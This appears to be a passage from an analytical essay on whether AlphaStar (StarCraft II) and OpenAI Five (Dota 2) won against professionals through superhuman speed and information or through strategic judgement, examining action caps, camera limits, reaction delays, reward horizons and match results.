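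A stronger reply is that choosing good actions quickly is itself a form of intelligence, and Korzekwa's figures lend this some support. Professionals can press keys at 600 APM but usually fight at 200–350, so perhaps they are slowed in battle by having to work out what to do. On this view, AlphaStar beat MaNa much as a strong chess player beats a weaker one when both have only seconds to move. Irpan was impressed by how well AlphaStar judged when to advance and when to retreat, which depends on each side's position and units and on a guess about where the rest of the enemy army is.

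Part of the difference must be physical, though, because people have to aim a mouse in battle and AlphaStar didn't. We can't tell from Korzekwa's data how much of the human slowdown comes from thinking. Even if all of it did, that would show only that AlphaStar made quick decisions well in battle, not that it was good at strategy.

AlphaStar fought at unusually high speed in all five games against MaNa, so the critics' case doesn't depend on the mass-Stalker battle. AlphaStar's defenders can also point out that this was only one battle in ten games. According to DeepMind, AlphaStar used a wide variety of units and opening plans against TLO, so it didn't depend on a single trick.

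Speed can't be the whole explanation, since much faster bots had lost to professionals. Korzekwa thought AlphaStar's success meant that either AI can plan ahead, balance different priorities and develop effective tactics, or StarCraft requires less of this than it appears to, at least at a high level.

Slowing down the December agents wouldn't have been enough to decide between these possibilities, because they had learned strategies that suited their speed. An agent trained under a lower cap might never have built so many Stalkers. Irpan suggested tightening the caps, perhaps adding a limit on actions within one second, and retraining the agent. He reasoned that if relying on fast control had kept AlphaStar from learning stronger strategies, a tighter cap should force it to learn something new.

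## What changed when AlphaStar's action rate and view were restricted?

During 2019, DeepMind did much of what Irpan had suggested. It cut the cap on AlphaStar's actions by more than half, made the agent view the game through a camera, trained it again, and entered it in ranked online games against the public. The new agent reached Grandmaster level with all three races, although its ratings were below that of TLO, whom the December agents had beaten 5–0. DeepMind also trained versions of the agent under different caps. Halving the new cap barely changed the agent's strength, and removing it made the agent weaker.

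### The new limits

Software called the monitoring layer sat between AlphaStar and the game and let through at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, down from 50 in December. Repeated orders, such as a string of orders for the same kind of soldier, didn't count toward the cap, but camera movements did. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals said that limits over longer periods also kept the average rate reasonable.

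This cap of 22 actions in five seconds still allowed up to 66 actions on the game's counter, or 792 APM, because each action can count as three. The professionals in Korzekwa's recordings usually peaked at 17 to 29 counted actions in five seconds of combat, so an agent that used all 22 actions in a battle could still have directed individual units faster than they did. As in December, the five-second limit alone wouldn't stop it from giving all its orders within about a second. Korzekwa, writing before DeepMind published the details, understood that there was also a limit per second, but Vinyals and colleagues don't describe one.

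The AlphaStar paper lists reaction delays among the agent's constraints but describes no artificial delay. The 110 milliseconds of lag and computation applied in live games but not in training, and the agent chose how long to wait between observations. If every wait lasted the average 370 milliseconds, an enemy would appear halfway through a wait on average, so the typical reaction would take 185 + 110 = 295 milliseconds. The true average must be somewhat higher, because the waits varied and an event is more likely to fall in a long wait than a short one.

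That is close to the 250 milliseconds that Berner and colleagues give for people, or a little slower. But AlphaStar could choose to look more often during a fight, so an average over whole games may understate how quickly it reacted in fights. DeepMind limited how often the agent could act, although Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported that it had limited AlphaStar's reflexes to those of experienced players.

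The camera was a bigger change. It showed a rectangle 32 game units wide and 20 high. If an enemy unit was outside this rectangle but within sight of AlphaStar's own units, the agent learned its position and owner, but not its type or remaining health. A human gets much the same information from the coloured dots on the overview map. Cloaked enemies didn't appear in the agent's data unless they were in the camera's view, so Dark Templars could now approach without AlphaStar knowing while its camera was elsewhere.

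### What still differed from a human player

The restricted agent kept several advantages over human players. The camera hid details only of enemy units, which implies that AlphaStar could still read the health of its own units anywhere on the map, whereas a human has to look at them or select them. It also received data on enemy units behind others on the screen, and on any armour upgrades of the enemies in view.

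AlphaStar could also select any set of units, wherever they were. Human players select units by dragging a box around them on the screen or by pressing a key for a control group they set up earlier. Korzekwa noted that the suspected AlphaStar accounts never used control groups, and that as far as he knew, everyone who plays at a high level uses them.

Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar couldn't act outside its camera view, but the paper says that only certain actions, such as placing a building, had to be within the view. For other orders, AlphaStar could pick a distant location more accurately than a person can by clicking on the overview map. Within the view it was less accurate than a person, because it chose every location from a single grid of 256 by 256 points covering the whole map. Vinyals put its precision at about half the width of a medium-sized unit. This affected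 move orders more than attack orders, since AlphaStar could target an enemy unit directly.

Vinyals and colleagues say that the agent didn't seem to exploit its extra freedom in selecting and targeting, because it had learned from people who lacked that freedom. This is plausible, but the evidence they cite, a statement by TLO, mentions neither ability. They also acknowledge that there is no universally accepted standard of fairness for real-time matches between people and computers. They chose their conditions after consulting professional players and Blizzard.

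### Ranked games against the public

DeepMind tested the agent on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which matches players of similar rating. In July 2019, players on the European server could opt in to being matched with AlphaStar, and most did. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and Battle.net picked its opponents and maps. Blizzard had changed its set of seven maps a few weeks earlier, so AlphaStar played only on the four that remained from the old set. Human players can also narrow their choice to four maps.

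Three versions played 360 games in total. The first had only imitated people and played 30 games with each race. The second had trained for a further 27 days and played 60 with each race. The final version had trained for 44 days and played 30 with each.

AlphaStar didn't stay anonymous throughout. According to Scientific American, players noticed after 50 games that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. They watched the recordings and saw actions that would be extremely difficult or impossible for a person. DeepMind then switched between several accounts when playing the final version's games.

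The imitation-only version averaged 3,699 MMR, and the 27-day version ranked in the top 0.5% of players. The final version won 61 of its 90 games. The last column of the table below shows Blizzard's approximation, Φ(d/568), where d is the gap between each rating and TLO's. TLO's rating was 6,336 over his 200 most recent matches.

| AlphaStar's race | Games won | MMR | Ranked players below it | Predicted wins against TLO |
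|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% | 46% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% | 31% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% | 19% |

DeepMind summarised these results by saying that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the server. But thirty games per race is a small sample. Under Blizzard's model, a rating based on 18 wins in 30 games has a standard error of at least 130 points, so luck could explain much of the difference between the races and all of the gap between AlphaStar's Protoss and TLO. Luck can't explain the overall level, because even if the Zerg rating were 260 points too high, the agent would still rank above about 99.5% of players.

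AlphaStar could play very well under the new limits, but its games don't measure how much the limits weakened it. The December agents had never played on Battle.net, and their 5–0 win over TLO came against his weaker race. The new agents also had to play nine race pairings on four maps instead of one pairing on one map, which would make them harder to train even with no change in speed.

AlphaStar's opponents in the Battle.net test also mostly didn't know they were playing it. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the test doesn't measure how easily someone could exploit the agent by playing it repeatedly. A professional preparing to play AlphaStar would study its habits, and some ladder opponents had already noticed odd ones.

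### Was the restricted agent slower than people?

Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar's peak action rates were substantially lower than humans'. They give the effective actions per minute (EPM) that StarCraft II reports for the final version of AlphaStar and for human players. The 99.9% columns show the rate that each exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar average | Human average | AlphaStar 99.9% | Human 99.9% | AlphaStar maximum | Human maximum |
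|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 | 571 | 873 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 | 587 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 | 823 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's averages were 3% to 13% higher than people's, and its peaks were much lower. But the human peaks can't all reflect skilled control. The Zerg maximum of 4,166 EPM is about 69 commands a second, which a person can produce only by holding down a key, as Zerg players do to turn a batch of larvae into soldiers. The action counts that DeepMind published in January had the same flaw.

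AlphaStar wasted a smaller share of its actions than people did. It averaged 200 APM as Terran, 205 as Protoss and 259 as Zerg, compared with 260, 234 and 317 for people. Based on the ratio of EPM to APM, 81% to 92% of AlphaStar's commands were effective, compared with 65% to 71% of people's. If the agent had picked up unnecessary clicks by imitating humans, as Pietikäinen argued, it had lost most of them by this point.

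Neither count separates battles from the rest of the game, so they don't show whether AlphaStar still fought faster than people. Korzekwa looked at some recordings that players had posted of games against suspected AlphaStar accounts. These accounts peaked at only about 380 APM, outside combat, whereas the December agents had fought in bursts near 500. He stressed that he hadn't studied these games as closely as the December ones. He wrote in September, so his recordings probably came from the 27-day version and earlier. The final version's 99.9% figures of 537 to 823 APM are well above his 380, though he may have averaged over a longer period than the game does.

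His observation is still the best sign that DeepMind had dealt with the main complaint about the December games. If AlphaStar stayed below 380 APM in combat, it was within or close to the 200–350 APM at which professionals usually fight. However, it still didn't make the slips that people make at that speed.

### What happened when DeepMind changed the cap

Vinyals and colleagues also trained separate agents under six different caps on action rate, so each could learn a style of play that suited its speed. They estimated each agent's Elo rating from 11,000 games against a fixed set of other agents.

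| Share of the normal cap | Actions in five seconds | Highest possible APM, without repeats | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 79 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 198 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 396 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 792 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,584 | 1,411 |
| No cap | – | – | 1,392 |

The third column assumes that every action counts three times on the game's counter, so it's an upper limit.

Converting these ratings into win rates is awkward. Vinyals and colleagues say that an agent with a lead of d points wins with probability

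1 / (1 + e^(−d/400)) ≈ Φ(d/400)

but the two sides of this formula give rather different answers. The usual Elo formula has 10 in place of e, and gives a third.

| Comparison | Lead in Elo | Formula with e | Φ(d/400) | Usual Elo formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cap against 10% of it | 395 | 73% | 84% | 91% |
| Normal cap against no cap | 148 | 59% | 64% | 70% |

By any of these formulas, the agent played much worse when the cap was cut to 10% and moderately worse when it was removed. With the 10% cap, it was still far better than StarCraft II's built-in "elite" bot, which rated 603, and better than an agent that had only imitated people, which rated 936.

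The middle of the range matters most for the dispute over speed. Halving the cap lowered the agent's rating by only four points. With a quarter of the normal cap, the agent couldn't register more than 198 APM over five seconds, excluding repeated orders. That is slower than professionals usually fight, yet its rating fell by only 121 points, so the agent with the normal cap would beat it in 58% to 67% of games. Changing who the agent trained against made more difference. When DeepMind added agents to find weaknesses in the main agent and the rest of the training pool, the main agent's rating rose by 284 points.

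This is good evidence that AlphaStar didn't need a very high action rate to play as well as it did in these tests. The limits didn't remove every advantage in execution, because even the slowest agent could aim each order without a mouse and read the exact state of every unit in view.

### Why would a looser cap make the agent weaker?

It's surprising that an agent free to act more often did worse, since it could have chosen to act less. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that it may have focused on refining its control of units during training instead of learning a wide range of strategies. If better control in battle soon brings more wins, training will keep improving that control, and the agent may never explore plans that would bring more wins later.

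TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun something similar. He said that before the new limits the agents' play was "a little bit degenerate", and that they often favoured one kind of unit and won with a single perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies very soon after DeepMind tightened the cap. The mass-Stalker game against MaNa fits his description of the earlier play. The December cap of 50 actions in five seconds was about 227% of the new one, so the agent with 200% of the normal cap gives a rough idea of the effect of a similarly loose cap. It rated 129 points lower than the agent with the normal cap.

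The explanation is still a guess, because DeepMind published the variety of units that its agents built during the full training run but not the same data for agents with different caps. The amount of training could also be responsible. Every agent in the experiment trained for ten billion steps, and one that acts more often may use more steps per game, so it would have played fewer games by the time training stopped. With enough training, the agent without a cap might have caught up with or overtaken the others.

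Ten billion steps is about one-nineteenth of what the Battle.net agents received. They trained for 44 days, which comes to about 190 billion steps at DeepMind's stated rate of about 50,000 a second. DeepMind also published only one rating for each cap. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so it is precise for that agent, but a second agent trained under the same cap might have been better or worse. That variation could partly explain a difference of about 100 points.

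The opponents are a more serious problem for applying the result to people. They were all AI agents from DeepMind's own training. Some followed 17 set strategies, such as an early rush, and the others were early agents from the full run. They could all aim perfectly and attend to many units at once, so good control was less of an advantage against them than it would be against a person. Doubling the cap might therefore have made AlphaStar weaker against these agents but stronger against MaNa.

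Training also kept all the agents close to human play. They first learned by imitating people, and DeepMind then penalised them throughout training for choosing actions that the imitating agent would be unlikely to choose. It also rewarded them some of the time for following build orders from human games. These measures preserved a variety of strategies, but they probably also kept the agent with no cap from developing the most extreme tactics that its speed allowed. Without them, an agent might have gained far more from unlimited actions.

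The experiment used only Protoss on one map. Other races depend on control in different ways, so the value of speed might differ for them.

To avoid the complications of retraining, DeepMind also had the imitation-only agent play against itself with one side under various caps. The normal cap of 22 actions every five seconds did not change how often the capped side won, so ordinary human-style play fits within that limit, at least at the level of this agent, which rated about 3,700 MMR.

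### What the camera cost

Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of the camera by comparing two agents that had only imitated people. Against the built-in elite bot, the agent with a camera won 87% of its games and the one without won 96%.

This shows that the camera was a real handicap, but not how large a handicap it was for the agent that reached Grandmaster. Neither of the two agents had gone on to train against other agents, which might have taught them to use the camera better. The elite bot is also a weak opponent compared with a strong human. A professional can attack in several places on purpose, and that is when having to choose where to look should hurt most. (Vinyals and colleagues give exactly the same pair of figures, 87% and 96%, for the effect of further training on games won by top players. They don't comment on the coincidence.)

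DeepMind's January camera agent had almost the same internal rating as one without a camera, but it lost to MaNa. Korzekwa thought it seemed less able than the earlier agents to handle events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to divide its army. Those abilities had won the mass-Stalker game. However, the camera agent had trained for only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December, so he couldn't tell how much the camera contributed to the loss. He also thought MaNa might have found a weakness that the earlier agents shared.

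### What the professionals thought

TLO approved of the restricted agent in a statement that DeepMind published with the results. He wrote that it had excellent, precise control, but "certainly not on a level that a human couldn't theoretically achieve", and that it was better than people at some things and worse at others. When he attacked in several places, it no longer noticed everything at once, which he thought made it fairer and more human-like. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that he had also seen it make many mistakes, such as destroying its own units with an ability that damages everything in an area.

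TLO was well placed to judge, because he had played the December agents. But he had also advised DeepMind on the limits and co-written the paper, so his approval wasn't an independent check. He described AlphaStar's control as a level that a person could theoretically achieve, but it may still be one that no professional keeps up for a whole game.

DeepMind published comments from two other professionals who had advised it. MaNa said the action caps and camera view made for compelling games, though he could still spot weaknesses in the agent's play. Diego Schwimer, who plays as Kelazhur, said AlphaStar had "the reflexes and speed of the best pros" and a style entirely its own. If he was right, AlphaStar no longer had superhuman speed but was still faster than most of its opponents on Battle.net.

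Dave Churchill, who built UAlbertaBot and wasn't part of the project, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft agent so far, but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". He thought it remained vulnerable to strategies it hadn't encountered.

DeepMind and Blizzard brought AlphaStar to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention in Anaheim, on 1 and 2 November 2019. *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (Mamiit) reported that visitors could play against it, but gave no results. AlphaStar also played Serral, one of the best players in the world. In a discussion on the StarCraft forum TL.net (franzji, 2019), one poster cited tweets by TLO as evidence that AlphaStar had won 4–1, with both sides playing Zerg. Another poster thought that one side had played Protoss.

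A 4–1 win over Serral would be remarkable for an agent with AlphaStar's overall Zerg rating, which predicts that it would win only 19% of its games against TLO. AlphaStar did better as Zerg against Zerg opponents on Battle.net, winning five games out of six, which works out at 6,500 MMR, but six games are too few to be strong evidence. Serral was also handicapped because, according to the forum posts, he couldn't use his own equipment or set up his own hotkeys. Professionals rely on both to give orders quickly without thinking about which key to press, so Serral would have lost some speed and accuracy while AlphaStar's were more tightly restricted.

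## Did OpenAI Five win by reflexes or by decisions?

Because a Dota player controls only one hero, critics of OpenAI's Dota agents complained less about action rates than about how quickly the agents reacted and how much they could see at once. OpenAI replied that the agents won through coordination. In July 2018 it more than doubled their reaction delay, but it never published a measurement of how the change affected their play. The match record is more informative, because over the next nine months the agents went from losing to professionals to beating the world champions, without reacting any faster.

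### The one-on-one bot of 2017

OpenAI's first Dota agent played a one-on-one version of the game. On 11 August 2017 it beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on stage at The International, the biggest Dota tournament of the year. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists its results from the days before, including 10–0 against Arteezy and 6–0 against SumaiL, whom OpenAI called the top one-on-one player. SumaiL won two of three games against the previous day's version of the agent.

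Engadget's *AI beats top 'Dota 2' players in one-on-one matches* (2017) reported that the actions per minute of OpenAI's one-on-one bot were no better than an average player's, and that its choices made the difference. The bot did react quickly, in 67 milliseconds on average by OpenAI's later figures. Irpan, in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, doubted that limits on actions per minute would matter much in Dota. He thought computers had the advantage in moving precisely and knowing every unit's exact health. He had also heard that one-on-one play was mostly about controlling a single character, and he expected macro to be the harder problem.

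The bot's record at last-hitting fits his description. Players earn gold by landing the blow that kills an enemy soldier, so they have to time their attacks. OpenAI estimated that its bot would get about 97 of these last hits in ten minutes, out of a theoretical maximum of 101. OpenAI's hand-written script got 70 with no opponent.

The bot had nearly perfect timing, but players could still beat it. At The International, OpenAI let visitors play more than 1,000 games against the bot, and the visitors found three kinds of exploit. In the first, the player repeatedly lured the bot's soldiers into a chase around the map, until dozens were following and the bot's tower fell for lack of defenders. In the second, the player used two items to make their hero faster at the start. The third required landing several difficult attacks in the opening moments, and it was the only one that took great dexterity.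 Pajkatt, a professional, had already won a game by buying an item that the bot had never faced so early in a game. OpenAI then added this purchase to the bot's training.

### What OpenAI Five saw and controlled

OpenAI Five, which OpenAI announced in June 2018, consisted of five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. Dota runs at 30 frames a second, and the network acted on every fourth frame. Each copy could therefore take up to 450 actions a minute, but averaged 150 to 170.

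The agents read the game's state through its programming interface. In the final version, each copy received about 16,000 values at every step, including the position and health of every visible unit and how soon each ability would be ready again. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* pointed out that this let the agents calculate the exact range of their attacks, which human players can't do. Vice argued that we would probably call it cheating if a human had this kind of access in a competitive match. Irpan (2018) agreed that the agents could observe far more than any human but had no problem with it.

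OpenAI also restricted the game. In June 2018, both teams had to use the same five heroes, and neither could use invisibility, place wards (items that reveal part of the map), or fight Roshan, a powerful monster that guards a valuable reward. By August, OpenAI had lifted these restrictions and expanded the pool to 18 heroes. It later trained the system with as many as 25, but with the additional heroes the system reached only about the 95th percentile of players before the match against the world champions. The final version used 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

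A small pool removes much of the strategy from drafting, the process of choosing heroes. In an ordinary game, each team picks heroes that work well together and counter the other team's picks. All 117 heroes would allow about 22 quadrillion pairings of two five-hero teams. Seventeen heroes allow 4,900,896, few enough for OpenAI to calculate in advance the agents' predicted chance of winning with each pairing. A simple program then picked the hero for which the opponents' best reply would do the least damage.

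Other restrictions worked against the agents. OpenAI banned items that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have taken extra engineering. The ban probably removed one of the agents' best chances to benefit from superhuman control, since StarCraft bots had their greatest advantage over people when controlling many units.

OpenAI's programmers also made some of the decisions. They wrote rules that set the order in which each hero bought equipment and improved its abilities, which items it kept ready for use, and how it used the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. Choosing equipment is a strategic decision in Dota because the right items depend on the opponents and affect the rest of the game. Berner and colleagues explain that the project began with many scripted actions and gradually handed them over to the network. They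 left the remaining scripts in place because the agents had already become superhuman.

### How quickly could it react?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, explained the reaction delay of the June 2018 version to The Register. The agents looked at the game only on every fourth frame, so an event was zero to three frames old when they first saw it, or 1.5 frames on average. They could respond on the next frame, which made the average delay 2.5 frames. At 33 milliseconds a frame, that is 82.5 milliseconds, which OpenAI rounded to 80.

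In July, OpenAI announced that it had increased the agents' reaction delay to 200 milliseconds. It said this was much closer to human level but that it hadn't "seen evidence of changes in gameplay", because the agents relied more on teamwork and coordination than on reflexes. The Register (2018) reported that the increase was meant to give human players a chance.

Berner and colleagues give another reason for the final version's delay. Originally, the game would have had to wait while the network chose an action. Letting it run in the meantime used the computers more efficiently but delayed each action by one step, or four frames.

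| Version | Delay in frames | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 1 to 4 | 33–133 ms | 83 ms |
| Final | 5 to 8 | 167–267 ms | 217 ms |

The 200 milliseconds that OpenAI announced in July was probably this same 217, rounded down.

OpenAI published no win rates, ratings or other measurements of the agents' strength before and after the change to support the statement that play hadn't changed. Its paper includes experiments on the amount of training data, the number of heroes and several other settings, but none on reaction delay, so Dota has no equivalent of DeepMind's experiment with different action caps. Comparing results from before and after wouldn't have isolated the effect of the delay, because OpenAI also added wards, Roshan and 13 more heroes at around the same time.

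With a delay of 217 milliseconds, the agents probably reacted faster than people do during a Dota game. The human figure of 250 milliseconds comes from controlled experiments, and Berner and colleagues think people probably take longer in a game, where a player has to notice what has happened, decide what to do and move the mouse to the right place. The agents did all of this in 217 milliseconds, and the delay was the same for anything they could see, anywhere on the map. A human who is looking elsewhere may not notice an ambush for several seconds.

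The longer delay also did little to limit coordination. All five copies received nearly identical information at the same step, so all five heroes could start attacking a vulnerable enemy within about a quarter of a second. On a human team, each player has to spot the opportunity or hear about it from a teammate.

### How far ahead did the rewards reach?

If the agents didn't win through reflexes, they must have learned to make choices whose benefits came later. OpenAI's main evidence for this was its training method. The agents learned to maximise their total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward n steps in the future is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ sets how quickly rewards lose value.

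It is easier to understand γ as a half-life, which is how far in the future a reward has to be for its value to fall by half:

γⁿ = ½, so n = ln 2 / (−ln γ) ≈ 0.693 / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.998, the half-life is 346 steps. Each step lasts four frames, or 0.133 seconds, so this is 46 seconds. For γ = 0.9997, the half-life is 2,310 steps, or just over five minutes. OpenAI gives the same two half-lives and says it moved from the shorter to the longer during training. It noted that the longest half-life in the paper that introduced its learning algorithm was half a second.

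Berner and colleagues use a slightly different measure, the horizon, which is the length of a step divided by (1 − γ). A reward one horizon away counts for about 37% of its full value. The half-life is about 69% of the horizon.

| Setting | γ | Horizon | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018, early in training | 0.998 | 67 s | 46 s |
| June 2018, later in training | 0.9997 | 7.4 min | 5.1 min |
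| Final version, longest setting | about 0.99984 | 14 min | 9.7 min |

Even the longest of these half-lives is short compared with a whole game. At the start of a 45-minute game, the reward for winning would count for about 4% of its full value with the longest half-life and about 0.2% with the five-minute one. AlphaStar's reward for winning or losing had no discount.

OpenAI Five could learn good openings anyway because it also received rewards during the game. It gained points for earning gold and experience and for damaging enemy buildings, and lost points when its heroes died. OpenAI's staff chose these rewards using their knowledge of Dota. Destroying an enemy barracks, for example, earned slightly more than winning did, so the agents didn't have to discover for themselves that destroying buildings helps to win the game.

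In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues removed these extra rewards and trained an agent with a one-hour horizon, rewarding it only for winning. It learned to beat OpenAI's scripted bot consistently but needed much more training. In the games they watched, it coordinated fights fairly late on but played less effectively at the beginning. We would expect this if the agent had trouble connecting its early choices with a result that came much later.

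A long horizon can help, though. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with various horizons. Longer horizons produced stronger agents, up to the longest they tried (6–12 minutes), though the gains became smaller. The researchers concluded that training could find actions whose benefits come 6–12 minutes later.

The upper end of that range may not have mattered much. In 2019, OpenAI trained another agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of its code. Rerun's horizon never exceeded six minutes (a half-life of about four minutes), yet it beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. Berner and colleagues count the increase in horizon from 6 to 14 minutes among the changes that turned out to be unimportant.

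This doesn't mean that the agents planned several minutes ahead. The half-life determines how much a late reward counts in training, but not whether the agent finds the actions that lead to it. During a game, the network chose each action based on what it had observed so far, without searching through possible futures as chess programs do. It could learn, without predicting the position five minutes later, that giving up some gold to attack a tower usually works out well. Such a habit is still strategic because its effects last for much of the game, but it may fail when an opponent does something unfamiliar.

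Berner and colleagues looked for more direct signs of planning. They trained small extra networks to predict, from each agent's internal memory, which enemy buildings its hero would soon help destroy. In the first game against OG, the reigning world champions, two of OpenAI Five's heroes attacked a tower, and the predicted chance that they would help destroy it rose. When OG's heroes chased them away, that chance fell to nearly zero. The agents' memory therefore contained information about what their heroes would do next, but this isn't necessarily a plan, because anyone who can see two heroes attacking a tower can make the same prediction. The training for these predictions also gave little weight to events more than a few minutes ahead.

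### The match record

OpenAI Five beat several amateur teams in June 2018 and won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team. From August on, it played its major matches against much stronger players.

| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Game lengths in minutes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Won 22, 25; lost 36 | 18 heroes, five couriers per team |
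| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Won 17; lost 49, 39 | Five couriers per team |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | Lost 52, 46 | Third party chose the heroes, one courier |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Won 49, 48, 32 | Preset heroes in two games |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | Won 24, 25, 28, 26 | Same heroes on both sides in two games |
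| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Won 17, 32, 28 | Drafted heroes |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Won 38, 21 | 17 heroes, drafted |

(Berner and colleagues give exactly 31 minutes and 33 seconds for three of OpenAI Five's wins, including one in June 2018, so some of the lengths may be copying errors.)

On 5 August, in a match OpenAI called the Benchmark, the agents faced five players in the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) reports that after the draft for the first game, the agents estimated their chance of winning at 95%, although human observers thought the teams were about even. The agents won the first two games easily. For the third, the audience deliberately picked a poor combination of heroes for them. The agents estimated their chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and they lost.

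The agents reacted at least as quickly in the third game as in the first two, so quick reactions couldn't make up for a bad enough choice of heroes. But we can't tell from the Benchmark how much of the first two wins came from drafting. The agents had learned to predict results by playing against themselves, so 95% was roughly their chance of winning if both teams played like OpenAI Five. A human team might have got more or less out of the same heroes.

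The Benchmark also had an unusual rule that favoured constant fighting. Each hero had its own courier that could not be killed, whereas a team in normal Dota shares one that the enemy can kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that these couriers kept bringing healing items, so the agents' heroes could go on attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. This led to OpenAI Five's characteristic high-pressure style and meant that the agents rarely had to decide when to give up an attack, which is one of the harder choices in an ordinary game.

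OpenAI switched to the normal courier for The International later that month, after the agents had trained with it for only six days. The agents lost both games. OpenAI thought they had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game, and didn't think the courier change caused the losses.

The game against paiN is some of the best evidence for the critics. The agents' timing and coordination in attacks startled the commentators. Packt Hub reported that the agents killed more heroes than their opponents but had no cohesive strategy and missed opportunities to gather and use resources. Mike Cook, who researches games and AI at Falmouth University, similarly said the agents had impressive moments but made poor macro decisions. Kills bring gold and leave the enemy short of defenders for a while, but a team that doesn't use these advantages to destroy buildings can win most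 fights and still lose the game.

After those losses, OpenAI Five won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams. OpenAI (2019) credited the improvement to training with eight times as much total computation. The version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the August version. OpenAI acknowledged that the test favoured the newer agents because it used the current version of Dota, while the August agents had trained on an older one.

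Reaction speed can't explain this improvement, because the published delay was no shorter in April than in August. More training could have improved other aspects of execution, such as how accurately the agents aimed and timed their abilities. But Berner and colleagues also describe changes in the agents' decisions. Early in training, the agents looked for large fights instead of gathering resources. They could win in under 20 minutes if they got ahead early, but if the enemy avoided fights, they fell behind and couldn't recover. Later they learned to give more of the team's resources to their strongest heroes, and to avoid fights and gather gold when behind.

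The lengths of the games fit this account. In August, all three wins took 25 minutes or less and all five losses took at least 35. (The human teams surrendered in all three wins, which would have shortened those games a little.) By October, the agents could also win long games. They beat Team Lithium in two that each lasted more than 48 minutes. But OpenAI says little about how strong Lithium was compared with the August opponents, so weaker opposition may explain some of the difference.

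OG had won The International in 2018, so OpenAI could fairly claim the first AI victory over an esport's reigning world champions. Irpan noted that one ranking put OG only 11th by the time of the match, but he didn't think this mattered much because the agents had beaten so many other professional teams. As at the Benchmark, OpenAI Five predicted that it had an advantage before the first game began. OG's first hero pick alone raised OpenAI Five's estimate of its own chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%.

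From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against the agents in an event called the Arena. The agents won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%), but the human players had abandoned 3,140 of those games, some of them right after the draft. Without the abandoned games, the agents won 4,075 of 4,117 (99.0%). The event let many people look for weaknesses, and a few teams found ways to win repeatedly. Most opponents weren't professionals, so we can't infer from the win rate how the agents would have done against a top team with time to practise.

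### Were the agents quick, or did they judge well?

Blitz, a commentator and former professional who played against OpenAI Five in 2018, was most impressed by its teamwork. In comments OpenAI published that June, he compared the agents to "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". He estimated that they were only about average among Dota players at last-hitting.

It is surprising that OpenAI Five did not excel at last-hitting, since its agents reacted in 80 milliseconds and knew every soldier's exact health, and the one-on-one bot had been almost perfect at it. Last-hitting is the most common test of timing in Dota, so we would expect OpenAI Five to excel at it if it had beaten good amateur teams mainly through timing. OpenAI thought the agents were giving up gold for control of the map, since heroes who group together to attack a tower have less time for last hits.

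OpenAI Five made a similar trade between lanes, the paths along which each side's soldiers march. Each team has one lane it can defend more easily. OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up its own to take the enemy's, which forced the fighting onto ground that was harder for the enemy to defend. Professional teams had adopted this tactic in the preceding few years. Blitz said he learned it only after eight years of play, when Team Liquid told him about it. The agents discovered it without seeing any human games, although OpenAI's rewards for destroying towers would have encouraged them to pressure the enemy's side of the map.

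OpenAI also described how OpenAI Five set the tempo of a game. It ambushed opponents who had advanced too far, then grouped up and took towers before the other team could organise a response. It gave support heroes more gold and experience early on than they usually get, so the team reached its full strength sooner and could end the game before the opponents caught up. These choices about when to be strong and when to fight affect most of a game, and they are the best evidence in the early matches that OpenAI Five was good at more than winning fights. But they also suited an agent that was unusually good at fighting, because a team that expects to win most fights has good reason to start them early.

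OpenAI Five's skill at judging risk is harder to classify as reflex or decision. Human players tend to be cautious when their hero is low on health, but Berner and colleagues say the final agents seemed to judge precisely when an aggressive attack was worth the risk. Good judgement here can decide a fight, but it depends on how much damage each hero can do, how far its attacks reach and when its abilities will be ready again. The agents received much of this information exactly, while people often have to estimate it. Some of the computer's advantage in Dota therefore came from precise information, as Irpan expected in 2017.

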